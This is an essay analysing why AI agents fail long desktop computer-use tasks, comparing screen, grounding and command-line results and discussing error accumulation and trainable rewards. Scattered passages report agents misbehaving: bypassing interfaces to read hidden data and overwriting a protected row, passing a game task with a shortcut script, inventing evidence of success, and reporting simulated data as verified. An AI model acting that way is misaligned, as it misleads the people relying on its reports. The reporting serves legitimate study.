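In 2024, inaccurate clicks caused most failures in computer use. The best models now usually hit a visible, stationary target. Agents that can use code instead of the screen still fail at most long desktop tasks. Poor handling of the screen probably explains less than a third of the gap in task length between computer use and software.

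### Where a single action can fail

The same models that can write software for hours struggle with desktop tasks. In software they read and write text, which is what they were first trained to do. On a desktop they have to carry out every step by looking at the screen and operating it. To change a value in a spreadsheet, for example, an agent has to find the right cell, click on it and type the new value. People do this almost without effort, so it adds little to the time a person needs for a task, but it gives an agent many chances to fail.

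1. It takes a screenshot. This is a still image, so it leaves out anything in a collapsed panel or further down the page.
2. It finds the cell. Small icons and similar labels are easy to confuse.
3. It clicks and types. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 desktop tasks, describes agents that typed two values into one cell instead of two neighbouring ones.
4. It waits for the program to respond. If it acts too soon, or if the screen changes while it is deciding, the next click lands in the wrong place.
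5. It checks a new screenshot. Serious mistakes can be almost invisible there. When a language model judged 120 finished runs from the agent's notes and screenshots, it agreed with human reviewers on 95. A program that read the application's internal state agreed on 113.

A small, constant risk at each step could account for much of the drop in Claude Opus 4.8's success rate between OSWorld-Verified and the longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. The model completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, which take agents about 30 steps. If every step carried the same risk of an error the agent could not undo, that risk would be 0.6%. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the model averaged 190 steps when it took one action at a time, and the same risk per step would cut its success rate to 32%, compared with the 18.5% it actually achieved.

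However, the calculation would be the same whether the agent missed a button or forgot an instruction. Telling these causes apart requires evidence about the clicks.

### Clicking has become much more accurate

The original OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, as METR noted in its 2025 comparison. Agents have since become much better at locating the right place on the screen to click.

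ScreenSpot-Pro is a common test of how well a model can find things on a screen. It has 1,581 requests based on screenshots of professional software. For each one, the model gives a point on the screen, which counts as correct if it falls inside the target. *AutoFocus* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0.8%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

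Zooming in can correct many of the remaining errors. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) tested a specialised model that first picks a point on the full screenshot, then picks again from an enlarged crop around that point. The second pick corrected 184 wrong answers on ScreenSpot-Pro but made 42 correct ones wrong, often because the crop cut off the toolbar or panel that identified the target. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 82.7%. Consulting a second model when the two picks differed raised it to 85.3%.

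Models still have difficulty locating items on some interfaces. The same method scored 88.4% on screenshots from OSWorld but only 72.2% on UI-Vision, another grounding benchmark. The OSWorld figure leaves out 54 requests whose target was not on the screen, although a working agent has to recognise when a button is missing. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL found only 14.1% of the icons in computer-aided design (CAD) programs, or 40.6% with help choosing where to look. *GroundingPI* (2026) describes a small model that found more than 96% of desktop and web icons in an easier test but scored 66% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

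Multiplying an agent's grounding score across clicks does not reliably predict its success on whole tasks. At 87.3% accuracy per click, an agent that could never correct a miss would complete about 2% of tasks needing 30 clicks. Yet Yutori reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks using the screen alone. Most targets in ordinary programs must be easier to hit than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, or the agent must recover from most of its misses.

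More accurate clicking has also brought only modest gains on long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 23.1% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, while GPT-6 Astra missed 7.3%, or two-thirds fewer. On the offline tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, the share of missed checkpoints fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. The two models differ in many other ways, but if inaccurate clicking were the main obstacle, the share of missed checkpoints should have fallen much further.

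A breakdown of failed runs supports this. Dong and colleagues set aside scoring errors and unclear cases, then looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each of the remaining 122 failures from five benchmarks. The agent chose the wrong place or control in only nine, or 7%. In 36 others, it had a workable plan but kept repeating an action that did nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same.

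Those 36 runs are hard to classify. The agent could see that nothing had changed, so it may have read the screen correctly, but noticing the effect of a click is part of operating a screen. Counting these runs raises the share of failures caused by poor screen handling to 37%. The reviewers often disagreed about causes, so both percentages are approximate.

### Doing the same tasks without the screen

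WebArena provided an early test of whether the screen is the main obstacle, because its agents could read web pages as text. METR still found a roughly 50-fold gap there in 2025.

That result is evidence against poor visual perception as the main cause, but other parts of the interface may still contribute. The agents still had to work through menus and forms one action at a time. A text version of a page can also be long and may leave out visual relationships that are obvious in an image.

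A later paper, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026), tested two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, by installing them inside the OSWorld-Verified machines. Each agent received the original instructions but no special system for controlling the screen. Codex, running GPT-5.5, completed 54.0% of the tasks, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, completed 49.9%. After an audit of the results, the scores were 71.8% and 68.5%.

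Many tests meant to measure screen use can therefore be passed with typed commands. But the same models scored about 78% when they worked through the screen. METR estimates that the older Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon in software. An agent with that horizon should pass about 99% of two-minute tasks, or about 90% if a tenth of the tasks are faulty. Even with access to a command line, the coding agents did not come close to that level after the audit.

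Two other studies ran the same models on the same tasks through both the screen and the command line. *OpenComputer* let its command-line agent write and run any code. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let command-line agents change files only through ready-made commands for each program, so that general coding skill would not decide the result.

| Tasks | Model | Success by screen | Success by commands or code |
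|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% (71.8% after audit) |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% (68.5% after audit) |
| *OpenComputer*, 343 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 440 tasks | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 440 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |

Scores were higher with the screen in every row, but the low scores in the last two rows mostly reflect missing commands. The ready-made commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks that decided whether a task was done. When the researchers repaired the commands using their knowledge of the checks, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. That is an upper limit, because nobody repairing commands for real work would know the checks in advance.

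Even with repaired commands, agents completed a larger share of tasks by screen in some kinds of work. GPT-5.4 completed 88.2% of web tasks by screen, while GPT-5.5 completed 35.3% by command. Completion rates were also higher by screen for spreadsheets (61.1% against 41.7%) and presentations (78.1% against 65.6%). They were higher by command for note-taking and reference software, video work and CAD. These comparisons involve two different models, so small differences mean little.

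Two tasks show why agents sometimes do better with commands and sometimes with the screen. The first was to draw a four-page diagram with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. Every command-line agent succeeded by creating these objects directly. Every screen agent failed, and in the runs the researchers describe, the agent reached the step limit with most of the diagram missing. The second task was to add four chapter labels to an audio recording. Every screen agent did this through the program's menus, but the commands could not reliably create the labels.

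Agents do better with both the screen and a command line than with only one of them. *CUA-Universe* (2026) trained an agent to use the two together and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks. Adding the command line brought a net gain of 41 tasks, or 17 percentage points, over the screen alone. The test left out tasks that involved several programs, which make up most of the longer workflows.

The screen may be a greater handicap when an agent has to gather information about many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, a 2026 study of phone agents, used 45 tasks chosen to favour the command line. Command-line agents led screen agents by about 52 percentage points on tasks such as totalling or ranking many items. But the command-line agents included Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen agents ran much smaller models, so the interface cannot account for the whole difference. Even Opus 4.7 completed only 68.9%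 of the tasks.

Agents work more slowly through the screen than through the command line. In *OpenComputer*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 622 seconds per task by screen and 141 by command line. The extra time matters for cost and for tasks with deadlines, but it shortens the time horizon only if the agent runs out of time or steps.

Telling an agent which menus to use doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to spell out the menus, buttons and order of steps. GPT-5.4 worked 21% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task. Its failures must have come mainly from carrying out the steps or keeping track of them. In a separate sample of 80 failed screen runs, 39% failed because the agent didn't find or reach a control, and 61% because it made an error in the sequence, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping early.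 The researchers warn that the two kinds of failure often occur together.

### How agents approached long desktop tasks

Agents on *OSWorld 2.0* could use code as well as the screen, so its low completion rates do not measure screen use alone. GPT-5.5 used code, files and direct connections to programs for 78% of its actions. For Claude Opus 4.7, about 37% involved code and files and 37% involved the screen. GPT-5.5 finished only 13.0% of the tasks, slightly less than Opus 4.7, though it should have had a large advantage if the screen were the main obstacle.

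Avoiding the screen also caused problems. In one task, an agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 used the visible program and kept the workbook intact, but it missed one approval. Across 216 runs by the two models, the makers found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, sometimes by reading internal data that an ordinary user would not see.

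Switching between code and the screen was associated with worse results. MiniMax M3, which switched most, scored zero on 45% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. The makers suggest that indecision is itself a cause of failure. But switching could just as well be a symptom of a weaker model, which has more reason to abandon an approach that isn't working. Each model ran only once, so the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

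In another test, agents looked at the screen less often because they could batch their actions, carrying out several before taking another screenshot.

| Model | Actions per look | Looks per task | Actions per task | Tasks finished | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 190 | 190 | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 103 | 482 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 318 | 318 | 13.9% | 49.1% |
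| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 161 | 597 | 18.2% | 48.9% |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 both looked at the screen about half as often, took many more actions and finished slightly more tasks. Opus 4.8 gained only two tasks and Opus 4.7 five, so the gains could be luck. Still, if clicks often missed, performing several actions without looking should have clearly hurt the results. But the models could choose when to do this, and may have done it mainly for typing and commands that rarely go wrong.

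The makers then read through failed runs from all the models and identified five recurring problems.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing or outdated information | A chat message changes the purchasing rules, but the agent keeps following the old ones |
| Acting too late | A pop-up window moves before the agent's click lands |
| Poor grasp of specialised work | A three-dimensional model looks plausible but has the wrong dimensions |
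| Failing to check or repair the result | The agent submits an expense claim with wrong or missing details |
| Forgetting earlier findings | Exact amounts found early in the task are missing from the final claim |

Only the moving pop-up is clearly a problem of operating the screen. The specialised work is partly visual, and the other three problems could just as easily arise in a text-only task. The list comes from examples rather than a count, so it does not show how much each problem contributes.

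### Exact shapes and moving targets

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents' failures are "not about basic GUI control or coding" (GUI stands for graphical user interface), but it also blames "perceptual and interactive demands" for agents' difficulty with tasks that people find easy. Both can be true, because an agent that reliably clicks a stationary button may still be unable to judge an exact shape or catch a moving object. The second claim rests on very few tasks, because few tasks in the benchmark are easy for people.

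Visual and spatial precision matters in 45 of the 108 tasks. In one, the agent reads an engineering drawing and builds a support bracket in the CAD program FreeCAD. Agents produced brackets that looked right but had the wrong geometry, because the agents had not kept track of which measurement belonged to which part. More accurate clicking would not have fixed that mistake. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both failed the task, although GPT-5.5 tends to work through code and Opus 4.7 works more through the graphical interface.

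The two models are not consistently weaker on the 45 tasks involving spatial precision. GPT-5.5's partial score on these tasks was 51.2%, slightly above its 49.5% average for the whole benchmark. Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%, about five points below its average. Spatial precision is therefore a particular problem for Opus 4.7, but it does not explain why both models leave most tasks unfinished.

Moving targets, such as the pop-up window, are difficult because agents act slowly. In *OpenComputer*, GPT-5.4 averaged 16.5 seconds per step and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 20.8. In that time, many things on a screen can change, and countdown links and start-up prompts can disappear. Robots controlled by slow models have the same problem when their surroundings move.

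Better grounding cannot solve this, because the agent has already found the right place in an outdated screenshot. It needs to decide faster, watch the screen continuously or use another method, such as a keyboard shortcut. But only six of the 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen. Claude Opus 4.8 left about 86 tasks unfinished, so moving targets could account for at most 7% of its failures. Moving targets may be more common in other software, such as games or live monitoring systems.

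### What better screen handling would add

The breakdown by Dong and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much longer computer-use horizons would be if agents handled the screen perfectly. Claude Fable 5.1 finished 41.7% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* in September, which implies a horizon of about 65 minutes. Estimating its horizon without screen errors requires assuming that its failures have the same mix of causes as those in the audit, and that every run that failed because of a screen error would otherwise have succeeded.

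| Errors removed | Share of failures | Tasks finished | Horizon | Software horizon is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.7% | 65 minutes | 25 times |
| Wrong place or control | 7% | 46% | 80 minutes | 20 times |
| Also repeated actions with no effect | 37% | 63% | 3 hours | 9 times |

A 25-fold gap is 4.6 doublings. Removing these errors would close 0.3 to 1.5 of those doublings, or 6 to 31% of the gap. The gain could be smaller, because an agent that avoids a bad click may still fail later for another reason, especially in a long task. It could be larger in programs with dense, unfamiliar controls, where grounding is still poor.

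## Losing track of a long task

Poor handling of the screen probably explains less than a third of the gap between computer use and software. One possible explanation for the rest is that agents lose track of what they are doing. They drop a constraint they read at the start, miss a message that changes the task, guess when they should ask, or hand in work they have not checked. Agents make the same mistakes in text-only work, which helps to explain why long tasks fail in every domain. But these mistakes would explain why horizons are about 25 times as long in software as in computer use only if they were also more common, or harder to repair, outside software.

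### What stopped agents on desktop tasks

The makers of *OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark of long desktop tasks, audited runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 to find out why they failed. They had already tagged each task with the challenges it contains, such as following a tutorial or choosing between conflicting sources. For each challenge, they then gave every run one of three labels:

- Handled: the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it.
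- Blocked: the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- Untested: the agent never got that far, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut.

GPT-5.5 passed a task based on a fast browser game by running a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The task's makers labelled that run "untested" because it gave no evidence that the model could react to a moving screen.

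The audit found that all three models handled hidden state poorly. Hidden state means facts that a task depends on but the instruction leaves out, so the agent has to find them, remember them and keep them up to date. In one task, MiniMax M3 identified the right applicants but delivered only one of the CVs it needed. It missed files that applicants had sent by email and files behind links or passwords.

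The average scores do not show this weakness. The first four challenges in the table involve hidden state.

| Challenge | Tasks | Opus 4.7: finished | Opus 4.7: partial score | GPT-5.5: finished | GPT-5.5: partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring unstated facts | 43 | 18.6% | 50.4% | 14.0% | 47.3% |
| Tracking many items | 43 | 11.6% | 52.5% | 14.0% | 50.6% |
| Resolving conflicts between sources | 39 | 15.4% | 48.0% | 20.5% | 51.4% |
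| Keeping up with changes | 10 | 30.0% | 45.1% | 30.0% | 46.2% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 9.1% | 43.2% | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| All tasks | 108 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Both models scored close to their averages on tasks with hidden state and did worse on tasks with a tutorial, yet *OSWorld 2.0* calls the hidden-state challenges the lowest-scoring. Averages can mislead because most tasks contain several challenges, and an agent may fail at a different one first. The audit avoids that problem but relies on someone's judgment of why each run failed, so hidden state is plausibly the main weakness, but the evidence is not firm.

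An agent can find the hidden facts and still make mistakes in the finished task. In one 493-step run of the expense claim task, the agent found the employee number in an old report at step 139 and checked the charges against bank records at step 249. It then submitted a claim with errors in the daily allowance and some images missing from the attachments, and received a partial score of 76%.

Agents can also recognise when they need to ask the user for something. In an application for a visa document, Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate showed too little money, asked the user for another and checked the replacement before submitting. Weaker models submitted the application without evidence of enough money. Only six of the 108 tasks test this skill, so they give little idea of how often agents guess instead of asking.

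A second set of labels records every problem that occurred in a run, whether or not it caused the failure. GPT-5.5 drafted these labels from reports on the runs, and people checked them.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 (108 runs) | Opus 4.7 (108 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early or wrongly treated the work as done | 90 | 86 |
| Strayed from the goal or plan | 52 | 58 |
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 22 | 50 |
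| Ran out of steps or time | 1 | 26 |

Unfinished or unchecked work was the most common of these problems for both models. Opus 4.7 had trouble with the screen almost as often as it strayed from its goal, so perception could also be a serious problem for that model.

Agents spent little effort correcting themselves. The makers classified what agents were doing in each stretch of five steps, and recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of every model's effort. Verification made up about 10%, so agents did check their results but seldom changed anything afterwards. The low share for recovery and repair is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for people, because a good repair may take only a step or two.

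### Failures that come in groups

Claude Opus 4.8's average partial score in June was 54.8%. If it had passed each of a task's 27 or so checkpoints independently at that rate, its chance of finishing the task would have been

0.548^27 ≈ 0.00000009

or about one in ten million. In fact it finished 20.6% of the tasks.

The calculation is approximate because checkpoints carry different weights and their number varies between tasks, but these details cannot explain the difference. If checkpoints were independent, the agent would finish only 5% of tasks even with five checkpoints per task. It would finish 20.6% only if tasks had two or three checkpoints each.

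The checkpoints must therefore pass or fail in groups. The agent may find some tasks easy and lack the skills for others, or a single early mistake may cause many checkpoints to fail. For example, an agent that misreads the company's expense rules may enter the wrong account code on every line of a claim. Both explanations fit the scores, but only the second involves losing track of the task.

### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

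Researchers have studied how success rates fall as tasks get longer, looking for signs that agents lose track. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the half-life curve described earlier, in which the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

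Ord took the good fit between a constant failure rate and METR's data as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of those.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve in which the failure rate can change during a task:

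P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate during a task is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports estimates for k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent and a person with the same time horizon.

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
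|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a failure rate that falls during each task, as Ord had already warned in a 2025 footnote. A real fall during each task would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on, which is the opposite of losing track. Suppose that half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, and that an agent has a 10% risk of failure in each hour of an easy task and a 60% risk in each hour of a hard one.

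| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |

The apparent risk halves even though the risk within each task stays constant, because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones, which pull the average risk down. In November 2026, Zhao proved that constant rates alone can reproduce METR's type of curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it usually is.

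Repeated runs can partly separate the two explanations. In the example, two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 16% if it is hard, an average of 48.5%. A single attempt at a two-hour task succeeds equally often. Zhao proved that these two rates always match if failure rates are constant, attempts are independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If both one-hour attempts succeed more often than a single two-hour attempt, the risk of failure rises during a task.

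Zhao applied the test to METR's data by comparing attempts made at different times. The results pointed to a rising risk for the five strongest models in the older set of tasks, and for three of the five models that could be tested in the newer set. However, a test using all pairs of attempts, limited to the newer tasks for which METR had timed people, gave no clear sign of rising risk in any of the ten strongest models.

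Even a clear result would not prove that agents lose track, because METR records only whether a run succeeded at the end, and the first hour of a ten-hour task may be harder than a complete one-hour task. To test whether early steps are harder in a longer task, Zhao gave language models chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the same task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

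Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. This is direct evidence that models can do worse on identical steps when a task is longer. The models were small and used no tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents that can take notes and test their work.

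### The same mistakes without a screen

Coding agents that work entirely through a text terminal often go wrong early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, although a typical failed run lasted 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

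In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent continued as if the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. No error appeared until it tried to save the finished work at step 23.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
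| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misread output, ignored contrary evidence or acted too soon | 12.2% |
| Lacked the knowledge or skill | 32.8% |
| Blocked by the environment, or other causes | 9.4% |

The first three rows cover about 58% of failures. In these, the agent had the information it needed or could have obtained it, which supports the view that agents often fail at long tasks because they are careless with information rather than because they lack skill. There is less support for the idea that they gradually forget, since half of the decisive errors came within the first seven steps.

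Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. In 26% of failed runs, the agent invented evidence that it had succeeded.

A larger study found similar problems in newer models. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software repair, terminal work and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct, which made the failure hard to spot at the end.

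Mistakes also tended to follow other mistakes. In software repair, 3% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5% and 58%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one mistake leads to another. But some of the increase may come from combining easy and hard runs in the same figures, since wrong steps would cluster in the hard runs even if no mistake caused the next.

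*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where errors enter. It traced 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together, mostly on research questions. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

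Agents tried to correct their course in 34 of the 95 runs but never fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. These figures are less certain than those from the coding studies, because a language model labelled the runs. In runs that a human had also labelled, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time. The runs also came from older systems, so the failure rates may not apply to agents in late 2026.

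Simulated businesses test whether agents stay consistent over many linked decisions. In a simulated vending business that Wang and colleagues describe, every model had some runs that collapsed after the model misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. In *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates an online shop, some agents gradually stopped following up on their earlier decisions. Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and, with 83 days left, stopped filling empty product slots. It corrected the mistake only after day 285.

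Other simulations point to weaknesses in judgment as well as memory. *RetailBench* (2026) reports that agents gathered too little evidence, made superficial decisions and lacked a consistent long-term policy. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had agents run a fictional startup for 500 simulated days through a Python interface and found that current models still struggle to combine planning with adapting to change. A poor profit does not show which of these skills failed. The 500 days are simulated, so they do not measure how long the task would take a person.

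Long coding benchmarks give a more favourable picture. According to *Business Arena* (2026), they confirm that the best models can work coherently for a long time, but their environments do not change while the agent acts. Changing environments may matter in business, but they explain little of the difficulty of desktop work. Only ten tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* change while the agent is working, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each finished three of them, about twice their usual success rate.

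### Newer models, notes and checking

Newer models fail less often. The 2025 models that Zhao and colleagues studied passed 19 to 45% of their Terminal-Bench tasks, depending on the model and scaffold. In a later test by Rahman and colleagues, agents passed 81.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks on a single attempt. On OSWorld 2.0, the best completion rate doubled between June and September, partly because of corrections to the tasks. No comparable audit covers the newest models, so it is unclear whether they lose track less often or have mainly gained other skills.

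Written notes help only if the agent records the right facts. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated startup for a year but can see only its last 20 turns and a notepad. Agents that do not write down which clients are harmful repeat the same mistakes once the earlier turns disappear. Notes can also preserve an error. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the error was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

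Models are also poor at finding mistakes in long runs. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each failed run, the best result was 26.8% in software repair and 32.3% in terminal work. Catching a failure in time to prevent it is harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 watch for runs that could no longer succeed, and it detected at most 28.8% of them. Showing it the task's requirements raised its detection of neglected requirements from 3% to 22%, so a checker needs to know exactly what the agent was supposed to do.

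Training a model specifically to find mistakes worked better. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on labelled runs, then used it to choose the best of several complete attempts at each task. The last column of the table shows the estimated gain in time horizon, assuming METR's slope of 0.6.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Best attempt chosen by Scout | Time horizon multiplied by |
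|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.8% | 90.2% | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 1.2 |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 50.1% | 53.2% | 1.2 |

Even the largest gain is small compared with a 25-fold gap. The method also needs several full attempts, which is practical when an agent can work on copies of a program but much less so when each attempt submits an expense claim or sends an email.

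Recovery rates varied widely even between two kinds of text-only work. After a first mistake, agents completed 72% of the software repair tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. The software agents recovered more often even though they overlooked 76% of their mistakes, whereas the terminal agents usually noticed theirs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to feedback, because a failing test exposes a software error and a passing test confirms the repair. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. But if feedback is the main reason, agents could lose track as often in software as on the desktop and still finish much longer software tasks.

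## Checkable results and the training they make possible

A failing test shows a software agent where it went wrong, which may be why agents recover from mistakes more often in software repair than in other terminal work. Developers also use tests to train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This method works best where a program can mark attempts cheaply, as in code and mathematics. Models do worse on research and office work that requires human judgment, even when no screen is involved. But programs can mark desktop tasks too, so checkable results alone cannot explain why computer use fell so far behind software.

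### How a program's marks train a model

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times. A program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can learn methods that no person has written down.

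If all the attempts pass or all fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. When each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to sets of eight attempts, using METR's typical slope of 0.6.

| Length of task | Success per attempt | Sets the model can learn from |
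|---|---|---|
| Equal to the time horizon | 50% | 99% |
| 4 times the horizon | 23% | 88% |
| 16 times the horizon | 8% | 50% |
| 64 times the horizon | 3% | 19% |

Training is therefore most efficient on tasks near the model's current horizon. As the horizon grows, longer tasks become useful for training, if developers have enough of them. The real shares are probably lower than those in the table, because agents tend to pass or fail a given task consistently.

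Incorrect marks also weaken training. In *OpenComputer*, a language model and a program each marked 120 runs. The language model agreed with human reviewers on 95 of them, and the program agreed on 113. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time and each marker's error rate is the same for successes as for failures. About half of the runs that the language model passed would be real successes, compared with four-fifths of those that the program passed. Training on the language model's marks would therefore reward failures about as often as successes.

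It may not be possible to write a program that checks the answer to an open-ended question, such as which research project to pursue. A person can judge the answer, but this is slow and much more expensive, and the right choice may not be clear for months.

### Faster progress in code and mathematics

Progress has sped up mostly in fields where results are easy to check reliably. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability: Epoch's general index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and the coding test WeirdML V2. For each measure, it fitted eight possible growth curves to the results of earlier models and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later ones.

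All the measures except WeirdML V2 showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines fit the trend best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies had targeted and where programs can easily check the answers.

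Besides reinforcement learning, another possible cause is the extra computing power that companies give models for each answer. Companies began increasing both at about the same time, and the data cannot separate the two effects. The study also cannot show that work a program cannot mark improved more slowly, because none of the four measures focuses on such work.

WeirdML V2 is an exception because a program can grade it, yet progress on it followed a single straight line. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI says recent training has not focused on. This suggests that checkable results speed up progress only when developers train models on similar tasks. But the data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the study could have missed an acceleration.

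### Research tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update is a more direct test because it compares checkable tasks with judgment tasks in the same field, AI research. Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, but that the results on judgment tasks were worse.

In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the proposals and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Faisal also reports that rating and says that no proposal was good enough for METR. The rating and the rejection can both be true if the bar marks acceptable work rather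 than work that METR would use.

The standard was demanding because a useful proposal had to fill a gap in METR's existing tests, which METR's researchers know far better than outsiders do. A capable researcher from another organisation might also fail, so the result does not show that models are worse than people at designing evaluations in general.

The other task, scoring the quality of philosophical arguments, does include a human comparison, and models did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a similar test in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one with a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Once people have rated the arguments, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs. Developers could therefore train models on this kind of judgment too, but they would first have to pay experts for the ratings, and the model would learn to imitate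 those experts' opinions.

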